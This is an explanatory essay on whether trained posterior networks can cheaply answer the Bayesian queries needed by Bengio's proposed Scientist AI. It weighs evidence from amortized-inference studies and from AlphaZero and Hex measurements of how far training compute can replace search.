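# Train-Time versus Test-Time Compute Tradeoffs as Evidence on Amortized Inference

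## The claim that training makes Bayesian queries cheap

Amortized inference is a machine learning technique that uses a lot of compute to train a neural network once, so that the network can then answer many probabilistic questions with little compute each. The name comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large purchase by spreading its cost over the years of use.

The technique matters in AI safety chiefly because of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award and is scientific director of the nonprofit research organisation LawZero. He proposes to build a "Scientist AI", a system that estimates how probable statements are and pursues no goals of its own. Its probabilities should match those of Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of learning from evidence. Exact Bayesian reasoning about anything as complicated as the real world would take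 far more computing power than anyone has, so Bengio proposes to do most of the computation in advance, during training.

LawZero is still building the system. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes tests of each component at increasing scales. Much of the evidence on how much computation queries need therefore has to come from other systems, mainly programs that play board games and language models that reason at length before they answer. Both kinds improve with more training and with more computation during use, so researchers can measure how far one replaces the other. What those measurements imply for Bengio's proposal depends on exactly what it claims about the computation needed to answer a query.

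### What a posterior is, and why it is expensive

Suppose that it rains on 20 percent of nights and that a garden sprinkler, on a timer that ignores the weather, runs on 30 percent. Either one leaves the grass wet, and nothing else does. These are the prior beliefs. They allow four kinds of night:

| Rain | Sprinkler | Probability | Grass in the morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.06 | wet |
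| yes | no | 0.14 | wet |
| no | yes | 0.24 | wet |
| no | no | 0.56 | dry |

One morning the grass is wet, which rules out the last kind of night. The probabilities of the other three add up to 0.44, and the nights with rain make up 0.20 of that, so the probability of rain is now 0.20 / 0.44, or about 45 percent. This number is a posterior, the probability a reasoner should assign after combining prior beliefs with the data. If a neighbour then mentions that the sprinkler ran, only the two kinds of night with the sprinkler on remain. The probability of rain falls back to 0.06 / 0.30, or 20 percent, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass.

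Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) use the example of wet grass in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* to show why Bayesian queries can take so much computation. Reasoning from rain to wet grass is easy, but reasoning from wet grass back to rain requires marginalization, which means adding up every other way the grass could have become wet, including causes the question never mentions. Each further yes-or-no cause doubles the number of combinations, so ten causes give 1,024, thirty give more than a billion, and a hundred give about 10^30. This example has a shortcut because the causes are independent, so one can multiply the chances that each was absent. When causes influence one another in arbitrary ways, no known shortcut always works.

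For a Scientist AI, the unknowns include theories of how the world works. The prior favours short theories. In the usual version, a theory's weight halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer than its rival must make the data 1,024 times as probable to end up with the same posterior probability. To make a prediction, the ideal reasoner averages over all theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities, though no one can do this exactly. The safety case for the whole approach rests on this averaging. If two theories explain the data equally well and one implies that an action is harmful, the average still assigns some probability to harm, whereas a system that had settled on the other theory would give no warning.

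### Computing afresh and training once

The traditional way to avoid computing the sum is to sample. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), the best-known family of sampling methods, takes a random walk through the possible situations, changing the situation a little at each step. In the long run, the walk spends time in each situation in proportion to its posterior probability. Given wet grass, about 45 percent of the steps would land on rainy nights. Counting those steps gives the answer, but a new question generally requires a new walk.

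The walks can also be very long. If rain and the sprinkler each occur on one night in a thousand and the grass is wet, almost certainly exactly one of them is the cause, and each is equally likely. A walk that changes one fact at a time can get from "rain alone" to "sprinkler alone" only through "both", because with neither the grass would be dry. Nights with both are about a thousand times rarer than nights with only one, so the walk typically takes around a thousand attempts to cross. If the walk stops early, the estimate will be near-certainty for one cause when the right answer is fifty-fifty. Bengio and colleagues have this difficulty in mind when they call MCMC methods potentially "very slow and inaccurate".

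Amortized inference replaces the walk with a trained network and never computes the sum. In the garden example, training starts by simulating many nights from the prior and recording rain, sprinkler and grass for each. The network receives only the state of the grass and outputs a probability of rain. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. For wet grass, the average penalty is lowest when the network outputs 0.45, because it rained before 45% of the wet mornings. If training also varies which facts the network receives and which it must predict, the same network learns to handle the neighbour's remark.

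The result is a posterior network, which is trained to return an approximate posterior for a query. It can do this in one forward pass, a single run from input to output, which is the least computation a query can require. Bengio's group favours more elaborate training methods, such as GFlowNets, which need only a formula for relative probabilities instead of ready-made examples. The answer is approximate in every version. Part of the error, called the amortization gap, arises because one shared network answers all queries, without a separate optimization for each.

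Train-time compute is all the computation done before anyone uses the system, including any searches run to produce training data. Test-time compute is the computation done for one query once the system is in use, whether for search, repeated sampling or a long chain of reasoning. If training uses *T* units of compute and each of *N* queries uses *c*, the total is *T* + *Nc*. Amortized inference raises *T* in the hope of lowering *c*.

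### What Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025

The 2025 design has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the data, and an "inference machine", called a posterior network here, answers questions based on those theories. Bengio and colleagues expect the second part to need far more computation than the first, as in Go, where the rules fit on a page of code but strong play takes a large network. The world model can, however, generate as many practice examples as the budget allows, just as the rules of Go can be used to generate endless practice games.

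They write that most computation would happen during training and that probabilities would then come quickly at run time. They cautiously say that inference at run time "can be much lower" in computation than with methods that compute afresh for each query, and that there "could also be" advantages over MCMC in handling situations new to the network. They do not promise any particular number of steps.

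The authors make a stronger claim about accuracy. They argue that it should keep improving as long as compute keeps growing, because the training objective has a single best solution, the true posterior, and the supply of synthetic examples never runs out. They contrast this with ordinary language models, whose accuracy is eventually limited by the supply of human text. But their argument concerns the limit and gives no rate of improvement, so it leaves open whether halving the error takes twice the compute or a thousand times as much. The authors also acknowledge that training can miss good theories. They compare it to mapping mountains with only an altimeter, where one can't be sure of having found every peak without visiting every spot.

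Finite compute also subtly distorts how the system weighs theories. To weigh a theory, the system must work out how well it predicts the data, and for complicated theories it has to use the inference machine to do so. A theory whose consequences take a lot of compute to derive will therefore look worse than it deserves. Bengio and colleagues accept this and compare it to the way chemists use approximations for molecules too large for the equations of quantum physics. That seems a reasonable way to do science, but it means that, at any feasible compute budget, the posterior that the network approaches leans towards theories that take less compute to reason with.

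The authors also don't expect the network's immediate answer to be enough for every question. With finite resources, they write, the network cannot compute the most accurate answer to every possible query, and answers given without deliberation may be incoherent or easy to manipulate. They would therefore let the system think for longer when needed, generating explanations and arguments before it settles on a probability. They model this on the search that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, ran before each move and on the chains of thought that recent language models write. They also note that the training methods had so far produced only short, domain-specific theories, from networks much smaller than frontier models.

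### The Predictor and the Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a later, more formal version of the design, in which a Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns a probability. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The target is the posterior obtained by conditioning a broad prior on a fixed dataset. Most text in that dataset appears as a record that somebody said something. Whether what they said is true is an unknown, called a latent statement, which the Predictor has to estimate.

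The Predictor can answer a question in two ways, named after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's fast and slow thinking. In "system 1", the network estimates the answer directly. In "system 2", a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes a small set of latent statements relevant to the question. The Predictor then estimates how probable those statements are, samples their truth values, and averages the resulting answers.

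In the garden example, an Explainer asked about rain given wet grass might propose the latent statement "the sprinkler ran". Given wet grass, the probability of that statement is 0.30 / 0.44, or 68 percent. If it is true, the probability of rain is 20 percent; if it is false, rain is certain, because nothing else could have wetted the grass. The average is 0.68 × 0.20 + 0.32 × 1, which is again 45 percent. A perfect Predictor gives the same number directly or by averaging, so averaging would waste compute. Averaging is worth the extra compute only where the direct answer is wrong and the component probabilities are easier to judge than the original one, as when a sketch of a proof makes a conjecture easier to assess.

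Answering a query takes more than one forward pass. If the Explainer proposed twenty sets of five statements, it would have to write a hundred statements, and the Predictor would then have to make 120 judgements, five per set for the statements and one per set for the final answer. These figures are only illustrative, since Bengio and colleagues say "a small set" without giving a size. They call the Explainer a "computational-efficiency device" because the full sum over latent statements is infeasible to compute.

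The slow route corrected the fast one in some of the models tested, but not in others. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, compared the two routes on seven ordinary frontier language models, none trained as a Scientist AI. In separate calls, each model gave a direct probability and the estimates needed to compute an average over latent statements. For the two most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the two answers differed by 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average. The other models were less consistent. On the questions where Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly inconsistent, the averaged answer was closer to the truth 64 percent of the time. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the direct answer had the smaller error. Averaging helps only if the model judges the latent statements well, and most of DeepSeek's mistakes were in those judgments.

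The accuracy claims in the 2026 paper are again about the limit. Bengio and colleagues assume that, as training continues, the share of queries on which the Predictor differs noticeably from the true posterior shrinks to zero. From this they prove that confident mistakes become rare. With a tolerance of 0.1, for example, a confident mistake is a case where the Predictor gives more than 95 percent and the true posterior is below 90 percent. The proof is short and sound, but they assume the convergence and give no rate for it. They call the error that remains at a given compute budget "computational uncertainty" and leave quantifying it to future work, so the paper doesn't establish how much compute a given accuracy requires.

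### Two claims about cost

Readers can easily draw two conclusions from these papers that are stronger than those in either paper, and one could be false even if the other is true.

The cheap-query claim holds that a well-trained posterior network answers a query with about as much compute as one forward pass. The total-cost claim holds that training plus all later queries takes about as much compute as an ordinary training run. Suppose that training takes as much compute as a trillion forward passes and that users then ask a hundred billion questions. At one pass per question, the queries use a tenth as much compute as training. At 500 passes per question, they use fifty times as much as training, even though 500 passes is far fewer than the 10,000 an MCMC run might take. Both claims can therefore be false of a system that uses far less compute than traditional methods. The cheap-query claim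 can also be true while the total-cost claim is false, if making single passes accurate takes far more compute than an ordinary training run.

The claim that one pass can answer a Bayesian query goes further than what Bengio's group asserts. The group says only that the amount of computation per query is "much lower" than when starting fresh, and both papers include extra run-time computation for the queries that need it. A single pass always returns some number, so the claim has content only if that number is accurate enough to use.

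The closest thing to a source for the total-cost claim is Bengio's interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that runs a podcast. Bengio said that a Scientist AI would use the same networks and training techniques as current models, with a different objective and differently prepared data, and concluded, "I don't expect the cost to be really significantly different." He was talking about training and did not extend the estimate to the queries that come afterwards. He added that trying the method out and scaling it up would have a cost of its own. When the interviewer suggested that a company using a Scientist AI to monitor its existing model would need about twice the compute, since it would have to train two models, Bengio called that "roughly right".

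One passage in the 2026 paper looks like firmer support. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "with the same dataset and compute as standard LLMs" when arguing for Claim 4.9, which says that a Predictor that approximates its target well loses none of a language model's ability to predict text. They argue that for any unfinished document, one can form the statement "the next word is *rain*" and a similar statement for every other word. Together, the Predictor's probabilities for these statements are exactly the next-word forecast that a language model would give. A Predictor that succeeds at the Scientist AI objective must therefore keep the information that next-word prediction needs, and the phrase about dataset and compute is part of that conclusion.

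So the passage covers the retention of next-word information in a Predictor that already approximates its target well. Whether an ordinary compute budget is enough to get accurate posteriors for latent facts is a separate, harder question, and it does not depend on how much compute each query takes. The paper describes the claim as an engineering requirement that has not been verified by experiment. There is also some reason to expect training to take more compute than usual, because the Explainer runs during training too. The system must therefore generate and score latent statements, which plain next-word training does not require. The paper does not estimate how much compute this adds.

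The system also has to answer more queries than users ask. LawZero explains that before the system releases an answer, it is to estimate the probability of harm from releasing it and the probability of harm from staying silent. Counting the answer itself, that makes at least three predictions for every question. A Scientist AI that vets another AI's actions would have to run such checks on every action.

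None of this counts against the proposal as stated. The stronger claims are worth examining because the proposal's practical appeal depends on them. A guardrail that needs less compute than MCMC but still too much to run on every action would not get much use.

### Three tests for the evidence

Game programs and language models mostly produce moves and answers, not posteriors, so results from them are only partly relevant to the two claims. It helps to ask the same three questions about each result.

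1. Does more training reduce the test-time compute needed for a fixed result?
2. Does the need fall all the way to one forward pass?
3. Does this hold for harder and unfamiliar queries?

To answer the first question, we need to measure how much test-time compute a given increase in train-time compute replaces at equal performance. If ten times the training lets a program play equally well with a tenth of the search, computation has moved from test time to training, which is the basic idea of amortization. Performance has to be held fixed because if a better-trained program plays better with the same amount of search, its improvement doesn't show that training replaced any of the search.

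Even when training compute replaces test-time compute at a favourable rate, the replacement can stop well before a single forward pass is enough. *From Prompts to Posteriors (2026)* reports experiments on language models that had to update their beliefs as evidence came in. The models violated Bayes' rule in both test environments when they answered without written reasoning. Written reasoning closed most of the gap, and the models then stayed consistent over ten pieces of evidence. Where the posterior had no exact formula, they also needed to write and run code. Potash's models reasoned too, using from 400 to 16,900 tokens (words or pieces of words, each of which takes a forward pass) on an average answer, so even their "direct" answers took far more than a single pass. Developers had not trained any of these models to output posteriors, and a network built for the purpose may do better.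 Still, the results show that a great deal of general training does not by itself make single-pass probabilities reliable.

The third question matters because a low average error can hide failures on rare queries, and guardrails are needed largely for those queries. Bengio and colleagues assume convergence in the share of queries that go wrong, weighted by how often each kind of query comes up. A network could satisfy that assumption while failing on rare queries for a long time. Difficulty does seem to matter in current models. Potash found that Claude Haiku 5.5's direct and averaged answers differed by the equivalent of about 3 percentage points near even odds on fault-diagnosis questions with a single hidden cause, and about 19 on questions that chained several uncertain claims together. Both sets of questions gave the evidence only in words.

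## How far amortized posteriors fall short, and what refinement adds

Nobody knows the correct posterior for most of the questions a Scientist AI would face, so nobody can say exactly how wrong its answers would be. For small statistical problems, however, a slow method such as MCMC can run long enough to give the posterior almost exactly. Researchers can then measure how far a network's immediate answer is from that posterior, and how much of the error disappears when they use more compute on the query.

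### Two ways to miss the posterior

A posterior network can be wrong because its output format is too simple to express the right posterior, or because it outputs a poor answer when the format allows a better one. The wet grass example shows both. Given wet grass, the probability is 31.8 percent for rain alone, 54.5 percent for the sprinkler alone, and 13.6 percent for both. Suppose the network can output only one probability for rain and one for the sprinkler, and its users must treat the two as independent. No pair of numbers then gives the right posterior. Unless one of them is 100 percent, independence leaves some probability that it didn't rain and the sprinkler was off, which the wet grass rules out.

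The usual measure of error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the approximate probability to the correct one, taken over situations drawn from the approximation. It is zero only when the two distributions agree, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The best pair by this measure gives the sprinkler a probability of 100 percent and rain a probability of 20 percent. It therefore gives "rain alone" zero probability, although the posterior probability of "rain alone" is almost a third. The resulting error of 0.38 nats is the approximation gap. If the network puts rain at 30 percent, the error rises to 0.41 nats. The extra 0.03 nats is the amortization gap, which a separate optimization for this query would have removed.

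Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, turned this split into something measurable. Let *x* be the observation, *z* the unknowns and *q* the network's approximate posterior. Define *L*(*q*) as the average of log [*p*(*x*, *z*) / *q*(*z*)] over values of *z* drawn from *q*. Because *p*(*x*, *z*) = *p*(*x*) × *p*(*z* | *x*), this average equals log *p*(*x*) minus the KL divergence between *q* and the true posterior. The divergence is never negative, so *L*(*q*) can approach log *p*(*x*) only from below. Now let *q\** be the best member of the output family for this particular *x*. Then

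log *p*(*x*) − *L*(*q*) = [log *p*(*x*) − *L*(*q\**)] + [*L*(*q\**) − *L*(*q*)]

or total error = approximation gap + amortization gap. One can estimate *L* without knowing the posterior. To find the amortization gap, it is enough to run an optimizer on a single query until *L* stops improving and see how much it gained over the network's answer.

Cremer and colleagues did this for variational autoencoders, which train two networks together. The decoder turns a short list of hidden numbers into an image. The encoder serves as the posterior network, taking an image and outputting an approximate posterior for the hidden numbers. They optimized the approximate posterior separately for each image, for at least a thousand steps, and estimated log *p*(*x*) with a long sampling run. They tried a simple output family, in which the hidden numbers are independent, and a flexible one.

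| Images | Output family | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | simple | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| Handwritten digits | flexible | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Clothing | simple | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Clothing | flexible | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Simplified colour photographs | simple | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| Simplified colour photographs | flexible | 1.60 | 42.12 |

On the photographs, the flexible family removed most of the approximation gap but did not reduce the amortization gap, which then made up 96 percent of the error. All these images came from the training set, so the result can't be explained by testing on unseen images.

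Widening the encoder's layers from 200 to 500 units, which roughly triples the number of weights, cut the gap on clothing images from 4.22 to 3.09 nats. But the larger encoder overfitted, and on images held out from training it did worse than a smaller one with a flexible output. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) proposed deliberately limiting the encoder's capacity.

These measurements are now mostly of historical interest, since the networks were tiny and the set of images was finite. A posterior network that trains on simulated examples, as Bengio's would, has an unlimited supply of them.

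### Whether more training closes the gap

*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues, 2026) studied a type of network much closer to Bengio's idea. A prior-data fitted network trains on tables of data simulated from a prior. Given a new table and one further row with a missing entry, it outputs probabilities for that entry in a single forward pass.

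Hülskamp and colleagues used small random neural networks to generate the labels in the simulated tables, which made the problem simple enough to use MCMC as a reference. With 24 chains per table, MCMC predicted slightly better than the trained network. The gap was largest for table sizes that were less common in training. Networks trained mostly on small tables fell short on large ones, and networks trained on an even spread of sizes fell short on small ones.

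For realistic priors no reference exists, so they trained several copies of a network independently and counted how often the copies disagreed about the most likely answer. When copies disagree, at least one must be wrong, though they can also agree on a wrong answer. Beyond about 10,000 simulated tables, adding more reduced disagreement only from 9.1 to 7.6 percent for one type of network and from 6.7 to 3.7 percent for another. The number of training steps stayed fixed, so these results show the effect of more varied data but not of longer training. Enlarging the network sixfold, from 1.5 to 9 million parameters, reduced disagreement from 7.5 to 5.9 percent.

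The remaining error came from a small share of inputs. Hülskamp and colleagues think these inputs are rare under the prior and so contribute little to the training penalty. If they are right, more of the same training will improve the answers for these inputs only slowly.

Averaging the answers of independently trained copies of a network helped at every size tested, up to 27.5 million parameters. Averaging several copies of one size roughly matched a single copy of the next size up. A larger network could therefore replace the extra forward passes, though averaging would have improved the larger network too.

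### Correcting the answer at query time

The simplest repair is importance weighting, which draws guesses from the network's distribution and weights each one by its correct joint probability with the observation, divided by the probability the network gave it. Suppose the network gives rain alone 20 percent, the sprinkler alone 70 percent and both 10 percent. In 1,000 draws, they come up about 200, 700 and 100 times. Their weights are 0.14 / 0.20, 0.24 / 0.70 and 0.06 / 0.10, so the weighted counts are 140, 240 and 60. Rain, alone or with the sprinkler, accounts for 200 of the 440, or 45 percent. This is the correct posterior probability, while the network's original figure was 30 percent.

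The correction can be large. In *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026), importance weighting reduced the error in the posterior mean from 0.047 to 0.012 across 18 test problems. The error in the covariances, which describe how the unknowns vary together, fell less, from 0.073 to 0.045.

Importance weighting fails when the network has nearly ruled out something true. If the network's probability for rain alone is only 0.1 percent, each such draw gets a weight of 140, and 1,000 draws contain one on average. The estimate for rain is 20 percent with no such draw, which happens 37 percent of the time, 45 percent with one, and 59 percent with two. Training on simulated examples with the logarithmic penalty offers some protection, because the penalty is severe when a network rules out what then happens. Networks trained this way tend to spread their probability too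 widely, but weighting can usually correct this when there are few unknowns.

With many unknowns, small errors multiply. If the network is off by a factor of 1.2 in the same direction on each of fifty unknowns, the combined weight is off by a factor of about 9,000. Sequential Monte Carlo deals with this by working in stages. It keeps a population of partial guesses, and at each stage it extends each guess by one unknown, weights the results, copies the good ones, and drops the bad ones. The compute per query grows with the number of guesses and the number of stages.

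The number of guesses sequential Monte Carlo needs depends on how good the extensions are, and a network can learn to propose them. *Inference Networks for Sequential Monte Carlo in Graphical Models* (2016) describes training such a network once and reusing it for new data from the same model. Paige and Wood give the example of a model in which each of many event counts has its own hidden rate. One learned proposal serves all the counts, so the network doesn't have to grow with the dataset. They note that training "may be quite involved".

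Semi-amortized inference takes the network's answer as a starting point and improves it with a few optimization steps on the query at hand. Kim, Wiseman and colleagues (2018), in *Semi-Amortized Variational Autoencoders*, also trained the encoder through those steps, so that it learned to give starting points from which the optimizer does well. On images of handwritten characters, they measured an upper bound on the average negative log-probability of an image, where lower is better:

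| Method | Steps per image | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 0 | 90.43 |
| Optimization from a random start | 80 | 90.27 |
| Encoder, then optimization | 10 | 90.20 |
| Encoder, then optimization | 20 | 90.05 |

Ten steps from a learned start did better than eighty from a random one, a clear case of training replacing test-time compute. But each method also trained its own decoder, which accounted for some of the gain. In a similar experiment on text, Kim and colleagues took a model trained in the ordinary way and added forty optimization steps at test time. This lowered its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, only from 62.7 to 62.3, while the semi-amortized model reached 60.5 with ten steps. Running the semi-amortized model for more steps than it had used in training brought no further improvement. Training it also took more compute, because every training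 step passed through the decoder several times, and limited memory made a numerical shortcut necessary.

Importance weighting, sequential Monte Carlo and semi-amortized optimization all check the network against a formula for the joint probability of unknowns and data. In Bengio's design, the Explainer's averaging has no such outside check, because every number in it comes from the Predictor.

### How many queries need the slow method

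When repairs that need less compute fail, one can still run MCMC. In *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024) combined the methods into a procedure that uses more compute only where a check fails, and they counted how often checks failed.

1. The network draws 2,000 samples from its approximate posterior. A test compares a summary of the dataset with summaries of the training data and flags any dataset farther from their centre than 95 percent of them. If the dataset passes, the network's answer stands.
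2. Flagged datasets go to importance weighting. The method fits a curve to the largest weights to see whether a few draws dominate, as in the example of rain at 0.1 percent. If they don't, the weighted answer stands.
3. The remaining datasets go to MCMC, with 2,048 parallel chains that start from the network's draws. A final check tests whether the chains agree.

They tried this on four problems with three to ten unknowns each. The table shows the step at which each dataset got an accepted answer.

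| Problem | Datasets | Network alone | Importance weighting | MCMC | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 523 | 357 | 87 | 33 |
| Yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 | 9,519 | 425 | 56 | 0 |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 | 7,213 | 1,215 | 69 | 29 |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 13,498 | 827 | 554 | 121 |

The network did worst on extreme values, where Li and colleagues deliberately drew the evaluation data from a prior twice as wide as the training prior. On yes-or-no outcomes, the training and evaluation data came from the same prior, and the test flagged 4.8 percent of datasets, close to the 5 percent it is designed to flag. The network's answers for the flagged datasets were still good. In real experiments, 85 percent of the mouse datasets and 90 percent of the human datasets passed the test with the network alone.

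For the human decisions, the procedure took 659 minutes including training, against an estimated 11,594 for running MCMC on every dataset. Training took 85 minutes, and the network then processed all 15,000 datasets in about one minute. Most of the time went to the few hard cases, with MCMC taking 526 minutes for the 675 datasets (4.5 percent) that reached it. Averaged over all datasets, inference therefore took hundreds of times as long as the network pass alone, even though nine in ten datasets needed nothing more than that pass. The claim that queries take little compute can thus hold for a typical query even when the average is much higher.

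Even when the network's answers were rejected, chains started from its draws converged sooner than chains started from random points on the extreme-value and human-decision problems. They had no clear advantage on the other two problems.

The "network alone" column counts datasets that passed an imperfect test. Li and colleagues found datasets that looked ordinary and still got poor answers. Where accuracy matters most, they recommend importance weighting for every dataset. At the rate they measured, that would take nearly eight hours for the human decisions, compared with a minute for the network alone. A safety guardrail would face the same choice, since it can't skip the slow check on queries that look harmless.

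### Familiar and unfamiliar queries

*BayesFlow 2* (2026) explains that amortized inference fails differently from MCMC under distribution shift, that is, when the queries in use differ from those in training. If MCMC converges, it returns the posterior of the assumed model, even if that model describes reality badly. But a network given data unlike its simulations can return something that isn't the posterior of any coherent model, and its stated uncertainty then has no clear meaning. The paper's software package for amortized inference therefore includes tools for detecting unusual data, along with the rest of the procedure that Li and colleagues use.

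The severity of the failure depends on the kind of shift. Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, trained two networks to estimate the 20 coefficients of a linear formula from noisy data, then changed the noise. When the noise had two separate peaks, the better network's mean squared error rose from 1.72 to 3.36, but its 95 percent intervals still contained the true values 95.5 percent of the time. Tripling the standard deviation of ordinary noise hardly changed the error, from 1.72 to 1.56. An exact posterior would have become less accurate, so the network's own error probably limited its accuracy more than the noise did.

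The worst failure in their study involved no shift between training and test problems. It occurred in another experiment, where the coefficients for both came from the same fixed list of possible sets.

| Possible sets of coefficients | Error, weaker network | Coverage of its 95% intervals | Error, better network | Coverage of its 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.248 | 98.0% | 0.043 | 99.9% |
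| 10 | 1.031 | 92.8% | 0.102 | 98.0% |
| 50 | 6.242 | 31.5% | 2.370 | 62.3% |

With fifty sets, the weaker network did worse than ridge regression, a standard method that does not use the list and had an error of 4.822. Yet exact inference is easy here, because a program with the list would only need to check which of the fifty sets fits the data. With ten or more observations, it would almost always find the right one. The networks had to learn the list from examples, and at fifty sets they gave confident wrong answers to queries of a kind they had trained on. A network's training can therefore be inadequate even for the kinds of query it covered.

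Low average error is even less reassuring when a system chains many amortized steps together. *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors* (2026) proves that a sampler built partly from learned updates can settle on a badly wrong distribution if the updates' errors fall on rare situations, however small the average error. Suppose a random walk should enter some state once in a thousand steps and leave it on the next step. If the learned update has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaving that state at each step, the walk will spend half its time there, even though the update's error, averaged over the true posterior, is less than 0.01 nats.

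Unfamiliar queries also affect the claim about total compute, because one way to handle them is to retrain the network. *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026), which uses a standard model of how people make quick decisions, points out that networks are specific to the experimental design and amount of data they were trained on. Training a separate network for every design takes enough compute to undermine the savings.

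The evidence supports the claim that a trained network can answer queries accurately with little compute, but only for queries that are both common in training and simple relative to it. Accurate answers to other queries came from further computation, and the network's reported confidence was a poor indicator of which queries needed it.

All these networks are very small. The largest has 27.5 million parameters, while BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, has 176 billion, or 6,400 times as many. Larger networks had smaller errors in most of these studies, so a posterior network the size of a frontier model might do much better on the same problems. But a Scientist AI would face problems with far more than ten unknowns, and most of those problems have no formula it could use to weight its answers or run MCMC.

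## Search and training in board games and poker

Board games pose far larger problems than the statistical ones above, and they have exact rules and a result that anyone can check. A program can compute before the game, by training, or during the game, by looking ahead. Programs that rely on training can play programs that rely on looking ahead, so researchers can compare both kinds of compute on one scale.

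### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero is DeepMind's method for learning a board game through self-play. Its first version, AlphaGo Zero, played only Go, and *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended it to two more games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The network could simply play its most probable move after one forward pass. AlphaGo Zero instead uses it to guide a tree search, which explores possible continuations one position at a time:

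1. From the current position, the program repeatedly follows the move with the highest score *Q* + *U*. *Q* is the average of the evaluations found so far beyond that move. *U* is a bonus proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*), where *P* is the network's probability for the move and *N* is the number of times the search has already tried it.
2. When the program reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it adds the position and runs the network on it once.
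3. It passes the new evaluation back along the path and updates the averages.

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 search simulations for each move. The search most often revisits moves that still look strong as it examines them further, so the moves' shares of the visits form an improved set of move probabilities.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 70 percent and move B 20 percent, but A loses a group of stones a few moves later. The search starts with A, finds the loss and shifts to B. After 1,600 simulations, it might have visited A 200 times and B 1,300 times, or 12.5 and 81 percent of the total. Training then adjusts the network to output these percentages directly, using the same logarithmic penalty as in the garden example, and to predict who won the game. The next time a similar position comes up, the network proposes B at once, and the search can use its simulations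 to look further ahead.

AlphaGo Zero amortizes search. It runs a slow search many times during training, and its network learns to produce the result in one pass. The rules of the game serve as a known world model, since they determine which position follows each move and who has won at the end. Bengio and colleagues have this arrangement in mind when they compare their inference machine to a Go network.

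The search result is a less reliable target than a posterior from a long MCMC run, though, because it is only a better guess than the network's own. It improves as the network improves.

Most of the training compute goes into the searches. AlphaGo Zero's longest run, which took 40 days, produced 29 million games. If a game lasts about 200 moves, the searches required roughly nine trillion forward passes. The network's weights were updated on about six billion positions, so the searches took several hundred times as much compute as the updates. Any estimate of what amortization saves has to include the compute spent on search during training.

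### The exchange rate in Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) provides the most careful measurement of how training replaces search. It uses Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Hex suits this purpose because a larger board makes the game harder without changing the rules.

Jones used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Copies saved during training brought the total to 2,800 agents, and each agent played 1,024 games against every other on its board size.

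Jones gives each agent an Elo rating, the measure used in chess. A player rated *d* points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the points in their games, which is 76 percent for a lead of 200 and 95 percent for a lead of 500. Elo only measures differences, so Jones fixed the scale by setting the rating of MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to zero. Random play on the 9×9 board has a rating of about −2,000.

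For each board size and amount of training compute, Jones took the rating of the best agent. These best ratings form a frontier that is flat near random play, then climbs, and flattens again at perfect play. On the climb, the fitted formula is

Elo = 510 × log₁₀(training compute) − 430 × (board size) − 4,400

with compute counted in arithmetic operations. Ten times the training compute is therefore worth about 500 points, and an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Setting the rating to zero gives the training compute needed for perfect play:

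| Board | Largest network tried | Training compute for perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 4 layers of 2 neurons | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | 8 layers of 16 | 7.0 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | 8 layers of 512 | 3.4 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | 8 layers of 1,024 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

Each step up in board size multiplies the compute required by about seven. The pattern is regular enough that Jones could fit the formula to small boards and use it to predict the frontier on larger ones.

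All these ratings come from agents that searched 64 positions, or nodes, per move. Jones then took agents trained on the 9×9 board and varied their search from one node to 512 to find the combinations of training and search that reach each playing strength with the least compute. On logarithmic scales, the tradeoff is a straight line. Each tenfold increase in training compute reduces the test-time compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15. The line continues down to a single-node search, which takes one forward pass with no lookahead. With a network of constant size, a hundred times more training would replace a 225-node search with a single pass.

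Jones had expected a unit of test-time compute to improve play much more than a unit of training compute, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. A search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them. Whether trading one for the other saves compute overall depends on how many moves the program will play.

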